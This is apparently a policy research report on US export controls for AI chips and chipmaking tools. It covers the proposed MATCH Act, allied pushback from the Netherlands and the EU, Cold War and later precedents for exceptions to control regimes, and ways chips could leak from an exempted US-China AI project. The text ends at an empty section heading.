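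Dutch ministers also object to the content of the MATCH Act. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) calls this one of the government's strongest warnings to Washington so far and reports that parliament rallied behind ASML. On 27 November Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

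Sjoerdsma also told parliament that the government was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the rest of the EU, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, which relays a Reuters report in the Chinese state-run Global Times. In early December the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. IO+ reports that Sjoerdsma planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill.

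A president who wanted China in a joint project might consider a request not to enforce the law. The White House would have its own reasons to avoid a new fight over chipmaking tools, and could offer the Dutch lenient enforcement if they kept their present controls. Congress would probably see this as a way around its law.

### What the EU could do in return

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is one of two EU laws that could serve as the basis for countermeasures. It lets the EU respond when another country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state. The Commission investigates, and member states then decide by qualified majority whether the pressure counts as coercion. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, restrict access to public contracts or limit exports. The MATCH Act looks like a fairly clear case of coercion, since it sets a date by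 which allied governments must change their policy. But German and French ministers would have to risk a trade war largely to protect a Dutch company's sales in China.

The EU's older Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws, and the Commission can add more to its list. In 2018 it added the American sanctions on Iran that President Trump was restoring, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they could not afford to lose the American market. ASML has even less freedom, because it needs American parts to build its machines. If the EU forbade it to comply with American controls, it would face punishment from either the EU or the United States.

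China has a similar law. Rules issued in 2021 allow its commerce ministry to forbid compliance with foreign laws that interfere with China's trade with third countries, and allow Chinese companies to sue for their losses. A Chinese court could therefore order ASML to pay damages for obeying Washington.

### ASML, Japan and South Korea

ASML opposes the bill as counterproductive. It has up to $9 billion at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it is close to everything ASML expects to earn in China this year, and dry DUV machines for Chinese fabs outside the restricted companies might remain legal.

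Japanese companies also have much to lose. IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among those the bill could affect, but the Japanese government is not known to have attacked it as openly as the Dutch government has. This does not show that Japan consents, because it depends on the United States for its defence and was quarrelling with Beijing over Taiwan, which gave its ministers good reason to keep any complaints private.

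South Korea is in a different position because both versions of the bill spare existing fabs in China that remain foreign-owned. This protects the factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two largest chip companies. The bill would also hold back CXMT and YMTC, their Chinese competitors in memory chips. South Korea's smaller toolmakers could lose sales, but Samsung and SK Hynix might gain overall, which would explain why Seoul has not led any opposition to the bill.

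### How the bill would affect a project exemption

The MATCH Act would give Washington more leverage over sales outside a joint project, but it would also make the project itself harder to carry out.

Exemptions A and B, which cover computing abroad and finished chips sent to China, involve no chipmaking tools, so the MATCH Act would barely affect them unless a restricted company ran one of the project's sites. The AI Overwatch Act would be an obstacle to exemption B, however. Exemption C would be much harder, because a new fab in China making advanced chips for the project would be subject to the countrywide controls on tools. This would be true even if foreigners owned the fab, since both versions of the MATCH Act exempt only foreign-owned fabs that exist when the bill becomes law. The House version would also class such a fab as a restricted facility, whereas the Senate version generally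 does so only if the owner or operator is Chinese. Each version's only waiver gives allies more time and does not release any machines. Officials could still approve a licence for the project under the House's presumption of denial if they found a strong enough reason, but under the Senate's policy of denial, Congress would probably have to change the law first.

The Senate bill could also block exports to allied companies that join the project. Its restricted facilities include those of any company with a joint venture or joint research agreement with Huawei, SMIC or the other named firms. If Huawei joined the project and Samsung signed the same research agreement, the clause, read literally, could cover Samsung's fabs, including those in South Korea, because the bill's ban on exports to restricted facilities is not limited to China. Congress surely does not want to cut Samsung off from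 ASML, but the project's lawyers would have to get the clause changed before any allied company signed. The House replacement omits the clause.

The MATCH Act would restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only for restricted facilities, because its countrywide controls cover chipmaking tools but not memory. If Washington waived its own rule on memory for everyone, the bill could still keep South Korean HBM from those facilities, but not from other Chinese buyers.

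The bill's test for allied controls might also cause arguments, because the House version counts looser licensing as a weakening of an ally's controls. That covers the kind of split between allies that is hardest to see. But if METI licensed deposition tools for the project at Washington's request, a member of Congress who opposed the project could call that a weakening too. The project's American sponsors would need a written rule that separated its licences from all others.

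### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The closest precedent for this mixture of selling and forbidding is from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales to it in January 1980. The embargo was unpopular with American farmers, especially as Argentina and other countries sold the Soviet Union grain instead. President Reagan ended it in April 1981, as he had promised in his campaign.

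Meanwhile, West European companies were signing contracts to help build a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas to West Germany, France, Italy and other customers. The Reagan administration opposed the pipeline because it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Western Europe more dependent on Soviet energy. European governments wanted the gas, and the contracts supported jobs during a recession.

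When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan responded with sanctions that stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines, and its Japanese competitor Komatsu picked up business. The sanctions also stopped General Electric from shipping rotors for the pipeline's turbines. John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were building the turbines, but had received only about 20 of the 120 or so rotors they needed.

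A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the same rotors under licence from General Electric. On 18 June 1982, Reagan blocked that source of supply by extending the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The extension applied to contracts already signed. Six weeks later, Reagan offered to prolong the agreement under which the Soviet Union bought American grain. American officials argued that buying grain used up the Soviet Union's hard currency, while selling gas would bring more in. European leaders mostly thought Reagan was protecting American farmers while expecting European workers to bear the economic cost of the sanctions.

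#### What European governments ordered their companies to do

France announced in July that its companies must honour their contracts. Dresser France had compressors ready to ship, but its American parent had ordered it not to send them. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services and legally compelled it to deliver. The first three compressors left Le Havre three days later.

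Britain used a 1980 law that allows ministers to forbid compliance with foreign trade measures. On 2 August the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, ordered four companies, including John Brown, to ignore the American rules. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally in Europe, supported the order and publicly objected to one powerful country blocking contracts that others had already made. Italy backed deliveries by Nuovo Pignone, part of a state-owned group. The West German government had no comparable power but told its companies that it expected them to deliver.

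Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, refused to supply seismic equipment that a French buyer had ordered for the Soviet Union. In September a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, finding that the United States had no right under international law to impose its export rules on a Dutch company in this case.

Washington punished companies that shipped by cutting off their access to American goods and technology, and later narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. Dresser France's parent company immediately shut it out of a computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data it relied on, and French government orders could not restore its access.

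#### How it ended

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to study their economic relations with the Soviet Union, sign no new gas contracts during the study, and strengthen controls on strategic goods. France immediately denied being part of any such agreement. The pipeline was finished, and Siberian gas began to reach France at the start of 1984. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts for reasons of foreign policy, but now Congress wants the president to go further.

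European governments had refused to let Washington decide the matter for them, but throughout the dispute they kept the allies' shared embargo on selling militarily useful goods to the Soviet Union.

### How far the parallel holds

A project exemption would repeat what angered Europeans most in 1982, because Washington would resume its own sales to a rival while telling its allies to forgo theirs. The inconsistency might look worse this time because the goods would be similar. In 1982 they were grain and gas turbines, but exemption C would let Applied Materials sell deposition tools to one Chinese fab while Washington stopped Tokyo Electron from selling similar tools to another. Washington would have to argue that the two fabs serve different purposes, and that defence would depend on how well anyone could check.

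However, Washington would start from a better position than it did in 1982, when European governments wanted the pipeline built and had no controls of their own on the equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict most of the important tools, for reasons they have defended to their parliaments. Washington would not have to overrule them if it only asked them to keep those restrictions. A clash is much more likely over the controls the MATCH Act would add, such as a ban on servicing or on the older immersion machines.

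Washington also has more leverage over the companies now. France could requisition compressors because they were finished and on French soil. The locked computer in Pittsburgh showed that it could not have done the same for a product that needed new parts and software from America every few months. The Dutch government could order ASML to service machines in Shanghai, but it could not order a factory in San Diego to supply the light sources. In a similar dispute today, the companies would probably give in to Washington long before their governments did.

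Washington gave up in 1982 partly because it needed European governments for other things, including the deployment of new American nuclear missiles the following year. In a joint project, it would need the Dutch and Japanese governments at least as much, to help check that tools licensed for the project stayed there and that no Chinese company used the project's name to order more. The Dutch government holds ASML's licence applications and the customs records of its exports. A government that had just been overruled on its own export policy might still obey the letter of an agreement, but it would have little reason to volunteer what such records show.

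## What happened when earlier control regimes made exceptions for a rival?

The 1982 pipeline dispute began when Washington imposed a new restriction, whereas a project exemption would lift an existing one for a single rival. Governments have made such exceptions several times. Western countries made thousands of exceptions to their Cold War trade controls, and the United States let China launch American satellites. Russia joined the International Space Station, and nuclear suppliers reopened trade with India. (India was not Washington's rival, but the suppliers had first organised in response to an Indian nuclear test.) The wider controls survived each time, but some exceptions did lasting damage, mostly where partners had not willingly agreed to them or where the country that benefited had promised little.

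### Britain abandons the China list, 1957

CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated trade controls against communist countries, began work in Paris in January 1950. It had no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) explains that members decided unanimously what to restrict and applied the decisions through their own laws, and that nobody could punish a government that refused. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools also seems to rest on national laws.

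During the Korean War, members agreed on a longer list of banned goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential". After the war, Britain, which traded with China through Hong Kong, and several other members wanted to close it, but Washington refused.

Governments that disliked the China list began by making more use of its exceptions procedure, which let individual sales through. Kalijarvi (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* that members presented exceptions worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Kalijarvi judged that these exceptions had "seriously weakened" the controls. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament in January 1957 that the procedure gave Britain "some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

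Mixed signals from Washington may have made things worse. Early in 1956, President Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that the United States would review the China list, and other governments interpreted this differently. The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* said that basic policy had not changed, but acknowledged that confusion about members' policies might have reduced "the vigor" of the committee's work. Washington had not yet lifted any control, so the expectation of a change may have been enough to make other governments less diligent.

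By March 1957, American officials were ready to offer a compromise, with somewhat looser controls on China and somewhat tighter ones on the Soviet bloc, but it came too late. On 30 May, after three weeks of talks, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same list for both. Kenneth Younger, an opposition member, objected that the discussions had really lasted "three years and more". Lloyd told the House that the other governments had apparently been waiting to hear from Britain and that he expected most to follow (Hansard, 1957). CoCom members dropped the differential that year, although the United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971.

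Ending the differential probably did little harm to security. The CIA estimated that it could save China about $35 million in prices and transport. China could already get many of the goods through the Soviet bloc at a higher cost. Lloyd also kept the ban on everything that CoCom denied to both China and the Soviet Union.

Britain and the others therefore abandoned the part of the controls that made least sense to them and kept the rest. Today's equivalent would be the Dutch government rejecting the extra restrictions in the MATCH Act but still refusing to license EUV machines for China. Exceptions multiplied for two years before any government openly broke with the list, so licences are the first place to look for a split among the allies after a project exemption.

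### A thousand exceptions a year

By the 1970s, exceptions to CoCom's common list were routine. The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The figures in this table are from *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and cover sales to all communist countries. Members withdrew the remaining requests or had not yet ruled on them.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | US share of requests |
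|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 41% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 44% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 43% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 39% |

The United States wanted the strictest controls but also used the most exceptions. It accounted for 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions that CoCom approved from 1971 to 1975, and for 500 of the 1,035 approved in 1978. Computers were the main reason, because they dominated the requests and American companies were often the preferred or only supplier. CoCom refused 101 requests in the four years shown, none of them American by the same count. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed.

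European officials called this hypocrisy. They also suspected that Washington was delaying European companies' requests in order to protect American companies. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, and the United States missed the deadlines more than any other member. In July 1978 President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, but he changed his mind in April 1979. By then the delay looked to some Europeans like a way to hold off competitors, although a French company eventually won the contract.

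Despite all this, CoCom held together. A government could cite its national interest and go ahead with a sale the committee had refused, but governments did so only about 12 times in 30 years, though they may have kept other awkward sales from the committee. The most likely reason it held together is that every member could block exceptions and also obtained some. The three allies have no such veto over American chip sales to China, and Washington has none over Dutch or Japanese licences.

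#### One computer for one oil survey

The sale of a single computer, the Cyber 172, was probably the closest CoCom came to a project exemption. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) reconstructs the case from archives in several countries. China wanted the machine to process seismic data for offshore oil exploration. The French and Canadian subsidiaries of Control Data, an American company, competed for the order, and the French one won the $6.7 million contract in 1974.

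The Cyber 172 sale needed American permission as well as CoCom's. In September 1975, Washington had turned down the sale of another American computer to China, the Burroughs B-7700, which would have had many uses and needed strict on-site inspection. The Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated but had only one purpose, so American officials were willing to negotiate. China rejected on-site inspection and formal end-user statements. Washington eventually accepted a letter containing most of the information the statements would have included, and Control Data offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months, with possible visits afterwards. China agreed but did not give the technician unrestricted access.

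The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and the oil-survey computer arrived in September 1979. Gong does not report any diversion, but with such thin safeguards, it might have gone undetected. The deal also encouraged France to sell China more computers, and in 1976 alone the French government asked CoCom to approve five such sales. A narrow exception can become a precedent even if the buyer respects its terms.

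A frontier AI project would be much harder to confine to its approved use. Seismic processing was one recognisable job that a technician could watch, whereas a cluster built to train a general AI system can do almost any computing work.

### CoCom turns towards China

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that in 1979 West German officials said CoCom might disintegrate if China got easier treatment than other controlled countries. French officials thought special treatment would make a mockery of the security interests the committee was supposed to protect. Washington went ahead anyway, and CoCom lasted another 15 years.

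The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led CoCom members to largely stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy they kept until 1989. In March 1980 the United States proposed treating China more favourably, and Gong finds that Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed. The French delegate wanted more discussion, but also asked the United States to stop holding up three French licences for China. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other communist country should benefit.

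In 1985 CoCom went further and let members license 27 categories of goods for China without asking the committee first. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) explains that the United States saw China as a strategic asset against the Soviet Union and expected trade to strengthen ties with China. The study also warns that China might yet become an adversary. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Western governments paused further relaxation of the controls. CoCom closed in March 1994 because the Soviet bloc no longer existed, and its exceptions contributed little to the closure.

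This exception for China is the most encouraging precedent for a joint project, because allies had predicted that the control regime would collapse and it did not. But they accepted the exception because they feared the Soviet Union more than China, and a joint project would have to offer them an equally convincing reason. Fear of dangerous AI might be enough if allied governments actually shared it.

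In 1979, the United States asked allies considering sensitive sales to China to approach it privately and avoid discussing special arrangements in CoCom. Japanese officials complained among themselves that the United States and Britain were putting diplomacy ahead of the committee's procedures, but decided to "calmly accept" this.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

From 1988, the United States let its companies send satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. The country was short of launch capacity because the government had expected the space shuttle to replace ordinary rockets. American launches also cost two to four times as much as Chinese or Russian ones, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critical assessment of a congressional inquiry into the launches.

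China was supposed to launch the satellites without learning how they worked, and a December 1988 agreement contained safeguards against misuse. After June 1989, Congress suspended these exports but let the president waive the ban for individual satellites, which presidents did until 1998. The rockets were also sensitive because China's Long March launchers came from the same family as its nuclear missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that the CIA compared 11 categories of technology in launchers and missiles and found six the same, four similar, and only the warhead unique to missiles.

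#### How know-how got out

Problems arose when launches failed. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. Hughes investigated the failure with Chinese engineers, and a single Commerce Department official cleared its report for release without consulting the Defense or State Departments. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had shown the engineers serious flaws in how they modelled the forces on a rocket in flight. Hughes denied helping China's missile programme.

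In February 1996 another Long March crashed seconds after lift-off, destroying a satellite built by Loral, another American company. Insurers demanded an outside review before they would cover more launches. At China's request, a Loral executive chaired it. The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, with no American government monitor present, and Loral sent their preliminary report to China before any official had seen it. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers pointed out that this didn't fit the flight data and suggested other places to look. The Chinese engineers tested those places and found the fault in one of them.

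American agencies disagreed about the harm. A Defense Department office concluded in May 1997 that "United States national security has been harmed", while the CIA saw no proliferation concerns at the time. The main concern in a 1998 interagency review was China's exposure to Western methods for finding faults, which could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable. China reported 28 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and October 2003. American advice may have contributed, but so may China's own efforts after three costly failures.

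#### The Cox Committee and its critics

A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox investigated in 1998 and published a declassified report in May 1999. It concluded that the companies had broken export law and that their information could make future Chinese missiles more reliable. Johnston and colleagues replied that the committee had produced no evidence that the information had led to better missiles. They also thought the government's rules were too ambiguous to make clear whether the companies had needed a separate licence. But they accepted that the example of rigorous fault analysis might help China design future missiles.

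Two years later, Cox wrote in *Satellite Exports*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, that only the companies had seriously questioned his committee's findings. The Stanford assessment shows he was wrong. But the government did pursue the companies. Lockheed Martin settled a separate case for $13 million in 2000, Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business, settled for $32 million in 2003. None faced criminal charges over the exports. Hughes and Boeing acknowledged that help to a launch operator could aid missile development. The evidence suggests that China learned something useful about reliability, but nobody has shown how much this improved its missiles.

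Both failures involved commercial pressure that a joint AI project would also face. The companies wanted working rockets, the insurers wanted an explanation, and the quickest way to satisfy both was to let engineers talk. Guards did not fully solve the problem. An Air Force officer who monitored launches told Congress that Hughes staff cared more about a successful launch than about security and often discussed sensitive information carelessly, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exemption B would send finished chips to project sites in China, where a failing data centre would create the same temptation to let engineers talk.

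#### Congress tightens the rules and Europe builds around them

The Commerce Department took over the licensing of commercial satellites in 1996. Congress returned it to the State Department in March 1999, which put satellites back under the rules for weapons, even for sales to allies. Johnston and colleagues found that no American ally supported these rules, that the State Department could not process applications predictably, and that some foreign customers no longer wanted to buy American satellites.

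The European company Thales Alenia Space got around the American restrictions by building Chinasat 6B without American components. A Long March rocket launched the satellite in July 2007, according to *China launches communications satellite* (2007). Company officials said that avoiding American parts added about 6% to a satellite's cost, according to *China Launches New Communications Satellite*. *Satellite footprints*, a page from the satellite vendor Sky Brokers, reports that the State Department did not accept that such satellites were free of American technology and fined the American supplier Aeroflex $8 million. In 2013 Congress allowed the president to move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules, but kept the ban on sending them to China.

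The Europeans were therefore reacting to the tighter controls that followed the exception. If a joint project led to a scandal, Congress might again punish allies that had no part in it. That would give ASML another reason to try to replace American parts, though it would find this much harder than Thales Alenia Space did.

### Russia joins the space station

Russia's entry into the space station is the clearest case of an exception that strengthened a control regime. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among governments to limit exports of large rockets and their main parts. India replied that the engines were poorly suited to missiles because their extremely cold fuel cannot stay in the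 tanks for long. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

The Clinton administration offered Russia something in return for changing the deal. Events moved quickly in 1993:

1. In July, Russia agreed to sell India finished engines but not the technology to make them.
2. On 2 September, Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed agreements in Washington. Russia promised to follow the missile export guidelines from November. The United States opened the way for Russia to join the station and to launch a limited number of Western commercial satellites.
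3. In December, the United States and its existing partners, Europe, Japan and Canada, formally invited Russia into the station.

NASA also agreed to pay $400 million over four years, mainly for flights to the Russian station Mir. Russia joined the missile regime in 1995. India received seven engines but did not successfully fly one of its own until 2014. Whatever the engines' military value, the bargain stopped a technology transfer that U.S. sanctions alone had not.

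The United States had agreed the main terms with Russia before approaching its partners, which annoyed some of them. The partners eventually agreed, partly because Congress had nearly cancelled the station in June 1993 and Russian participation made it more likely to survive. They also gave up little, since none of them was denying its own companies an order that would now go to Russia.

#### Where the bargain weakened

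Some Russian institutes and companies went on helping Iran's missile programme, and the United States imposed sanctions on several of them in 1998 and 1999. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from making extra payments to Russia for the International Space Station unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop such help. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA needed seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, and Congress relaxed the ban in 2005 so that NASA could buy them. From the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, Soyuz was the only way for American astronauts to reach the station.

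Washington had the most influence over Russia before Russia joined the International Space Station. Once American astronauts depended on Russian spacecraft, stopping payments to Russia would have hurt NASA too. The same could happen with a joint AI project that came to rely on Chinese staff, electricity or data centres.

Members of the missile regime wanted Russia to restrain its sales to other countries, so Russia could strengthen the regime by joining it. Controls on chipmaking tools differ in an important way because they exist to restrict China itself. A Chinese promise not to pass project chips to Russia or Iran would be worth having, but it would do nothing to persuade the Dutch government to keep refusing EUV machines to Chinese fabs.

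### The nuclear waiver for India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear trade by consensus. From 1992, its rules required every buyer of reactors or fuel, except the five recognised nuclear powers, to accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, which India refused to do.

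In July 2005, President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, mainly to build a partnership with a large democracy on China's border. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the other eight for its own purposes, which could include weapons. The United States then asked the suppliers to waive their rule.

Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted the waiver. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon, and the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel to be excluded. A first meeting in August 2008 failed. After heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement reaffirming its voluntary halt to testing, all 45 members approved the waiver on 6 September, without an automatic cut-off.

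Supporters argued that India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology and that some inspection was better than none. Critics replied that India got the benefits of disarmament commitments without making them, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium for weapons. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since receiving the exception, and the suppliers' group continued to function, tightening its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011.

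#### China's sales to Pakistan

The critics also warned that China would want similar treatment for Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and no comprehensive inspections either. China had already built one reactor at Chashma, and had agreed to build another shortly before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. Around 2010, it became clear that China would supply two more. China said a pre-2004 agreement covered them. The United States said China needed a waiver of its own, but the group worked by consensus and so could not act against China. China went on to build two much larger reactors near Karachi, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

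China might have sold the reactors even without the Indian waiver, since it had supplied Pakistan for years and based its legal argument on the older agreement. But after the waiver, Washington could hardly say that the rule allowed no exceptions for friends. It had to argue that India deserved an exception and Pakistan did not, partly because of Pakistan's record of selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That is a good argument, but making it encourages every supplier to decide for itself which of its friends deserve exceptions.

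The United States would have the same difficulty after exempting China for a joint project. If Japan licensed tools for a Chinese fab it considered harmless, Washington would have to justify treating that fab differently from the Chinese participants in the joint project.

### What separated the damaging exceptions from the others

| Exception | Did partners agree first? | What the beneficiary gave | Who profited | Effect on wider controls |
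|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ends the China list, 1957 | No; the United States objected | Nothing | British and other allied exporters | The extra China list ended; the common list survived |
| CoCom exceptions, 1970s | Yes, case by case | Assurances about use; sometimes access | American companies got almost half the approvals, allies the rest | Resentment, but CoCom survived |
| CoCom eases controls on China, 1980–85 | Mostly, after Afghanistan | Assurances about use; shared opposition to the Soviet Union | Exporters in many member countries | Two standards for communist countries; CoCom survived |
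| Satellites launched in China, 1988–2000 | Washington decided on its own | Technology safeguards | American satellite makers and their customers | Know-how leaked; Congress tightened rules for allies too |
| Russia joins the space station, 1993 | After the main US-Russian bargain | Missile export rules; a smaller deal with India | Russia's space industry; all partners shared the station | The missile regime gained a member; some help to Iran continued |
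| Nuclear waiver for India, 2008 | Yes, under pressure | Partial inspection; a voluntary halt to tests | Russian reactor builders and several uranium exporters | Harder to oppose China's sales to Pakistan |

These six episodes differ in many ways and are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a formal vote is a poor measure of consent. Every nuclear supplier approved the Indian waiver in 2008, and almost every CoCom member came to accept the turn towards China, but only the CoCom members had a common reason. The suppliers who gave way on India still thought the waiver was a mistake. A Dutch minister who licensed machines for a joint project after a week of calls from the White House would be in much the same position as those suppliers, and would have little reason to defend the remaining controls afterwards.

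Conditions worked best when the beneficiary had to change its behaviour before it received the reward. Russia cut back its deal with India and accepted the missile rules before its partners invited it into the space station. The satellite safeguards depended instead on companies, monitors and officials following procedures for years, while most of the money depended on successful launches. India's halt to testing has lasted without any automatic penalty, probably because India values what it gained and has had no pressing need to test. A promise can therefore hold without much enforcement if the country would want to keep it anyway, but it would be rash to assume that China would want to keep a promise about advanced chips.

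Whether the leading country profited from exceptions mattered less than Lisa Martin's work might suggest. She found that a leading country wins cooperation by making sacrifices itself. Yet the United States took nearly half of all CoCom exceptions, and the committee still lasted for decades. The waiver for India did damage even though American companies gained very little from it, since Russia was the only foreign country building reactors there in the years that followed.

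It seems to matter more whether partners can obtain exceptions on similar terms. In 1982, after two years of negotiations, Washington and Tokyo agreed to allow sales of both the Hitachi M-180 and the equally advanced IBM 3033 to China, although Gong describes both computers as powerful enough to help develop nuclear weapons. Equal treatment kept the two governments in agreement, but it did so by allowing twice as many sensitive machines into China. Exemption C, which would allow chipmaking tools into the project, would present the same trade-off if Washington licensed Applied Materials and then had to decide whether to accept a similar exception for Tokyo Electron.

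## How could chips, memory and tools leak out of an exempted project?

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods or know-how from a permitted user or use to a forbidden one. A project exemption would make diversion harder to detect. Under a complete ban, an advanced chip in a Chinese data centre is evidence that somebody broke the law. Once some chips are allowed there, an investigator has to show that a particular chip is not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that the H200 sales have already made enforcement depend on "timely, granular insight", and asks whether intelligence agencies would have to supply it.

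Smugglers today have to get chips across a border, where customs officers might find them. A chip taken from a project site in China would already be inside the country. Local police would have no obvious reason to stop it, because selling chips that the United States controls is legal inside China.

The project could also lawfully order more than it needs. Every data centre keeps spare chips because some fail, and outsiders would struggle to tell a cautious reserve from a surplus meant for someone else. Spare parts for a chipmaking machine fit any other machine of the same model, and an engineer who visits one fab can also advise another. Nobody can take back what staff learn, as when engineers from Hughes and Loral helped Chinese colleagues explain failed rocket launches.

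| What could leak | Exemptions that open the route | Why it is hard to spot |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | A, B and C | The hardware stays where it should be |
| Know-how | A, B and C | Staff have to learn things to do their jobs |
| Finished AI chips | B and C | They need not cross a border, and some genuinely fail |
| Separate memory stacks | C | They are small and easy to store, and packaging spoils some |
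| Chipmaking tools, parts and servicing | C | A machine can stay put and make chips for someone else |

### How many chips smugglers already bring in

Jensen Huang, newly reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

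*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

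The two results are reassuringly close, though both are based partly on the same press reports. The least well-supported number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch assumes about a quarter, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

Other evidence points to a large trade in controlled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but CNAS warns that the data are probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, in official figures for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons,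 so Epoch says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

Public records of individual shipments show much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low, but any large estimate depends heavily on assumptions about unobserved trade.

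#### The main prosecutions

| Case | Status | Chips, by Epoch's count |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | Charged in 2026 | About 80,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | Charged in 2025 | About 15,600 |
| Hao Global, United States | Guilty plea in 2025 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions, United States | Charged in 2025 | About 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, United States | Charged in 2025 | 400 |

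The Supermicro case is larger than all the others combined. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to another company, which allegedly passed most of it on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace $510 million of servers to China in April and May 2025. They also say the buyer could not have stored or used everything it ordered. The size of the orders was therefore a warning sign, but a joint project would have a plausible reason to place very large orders.

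Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is under investigation because of a similar mismatch. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. No court has found that the rest went to China, and Epoch accepts that none may have.

### What a small leak from a large project would add

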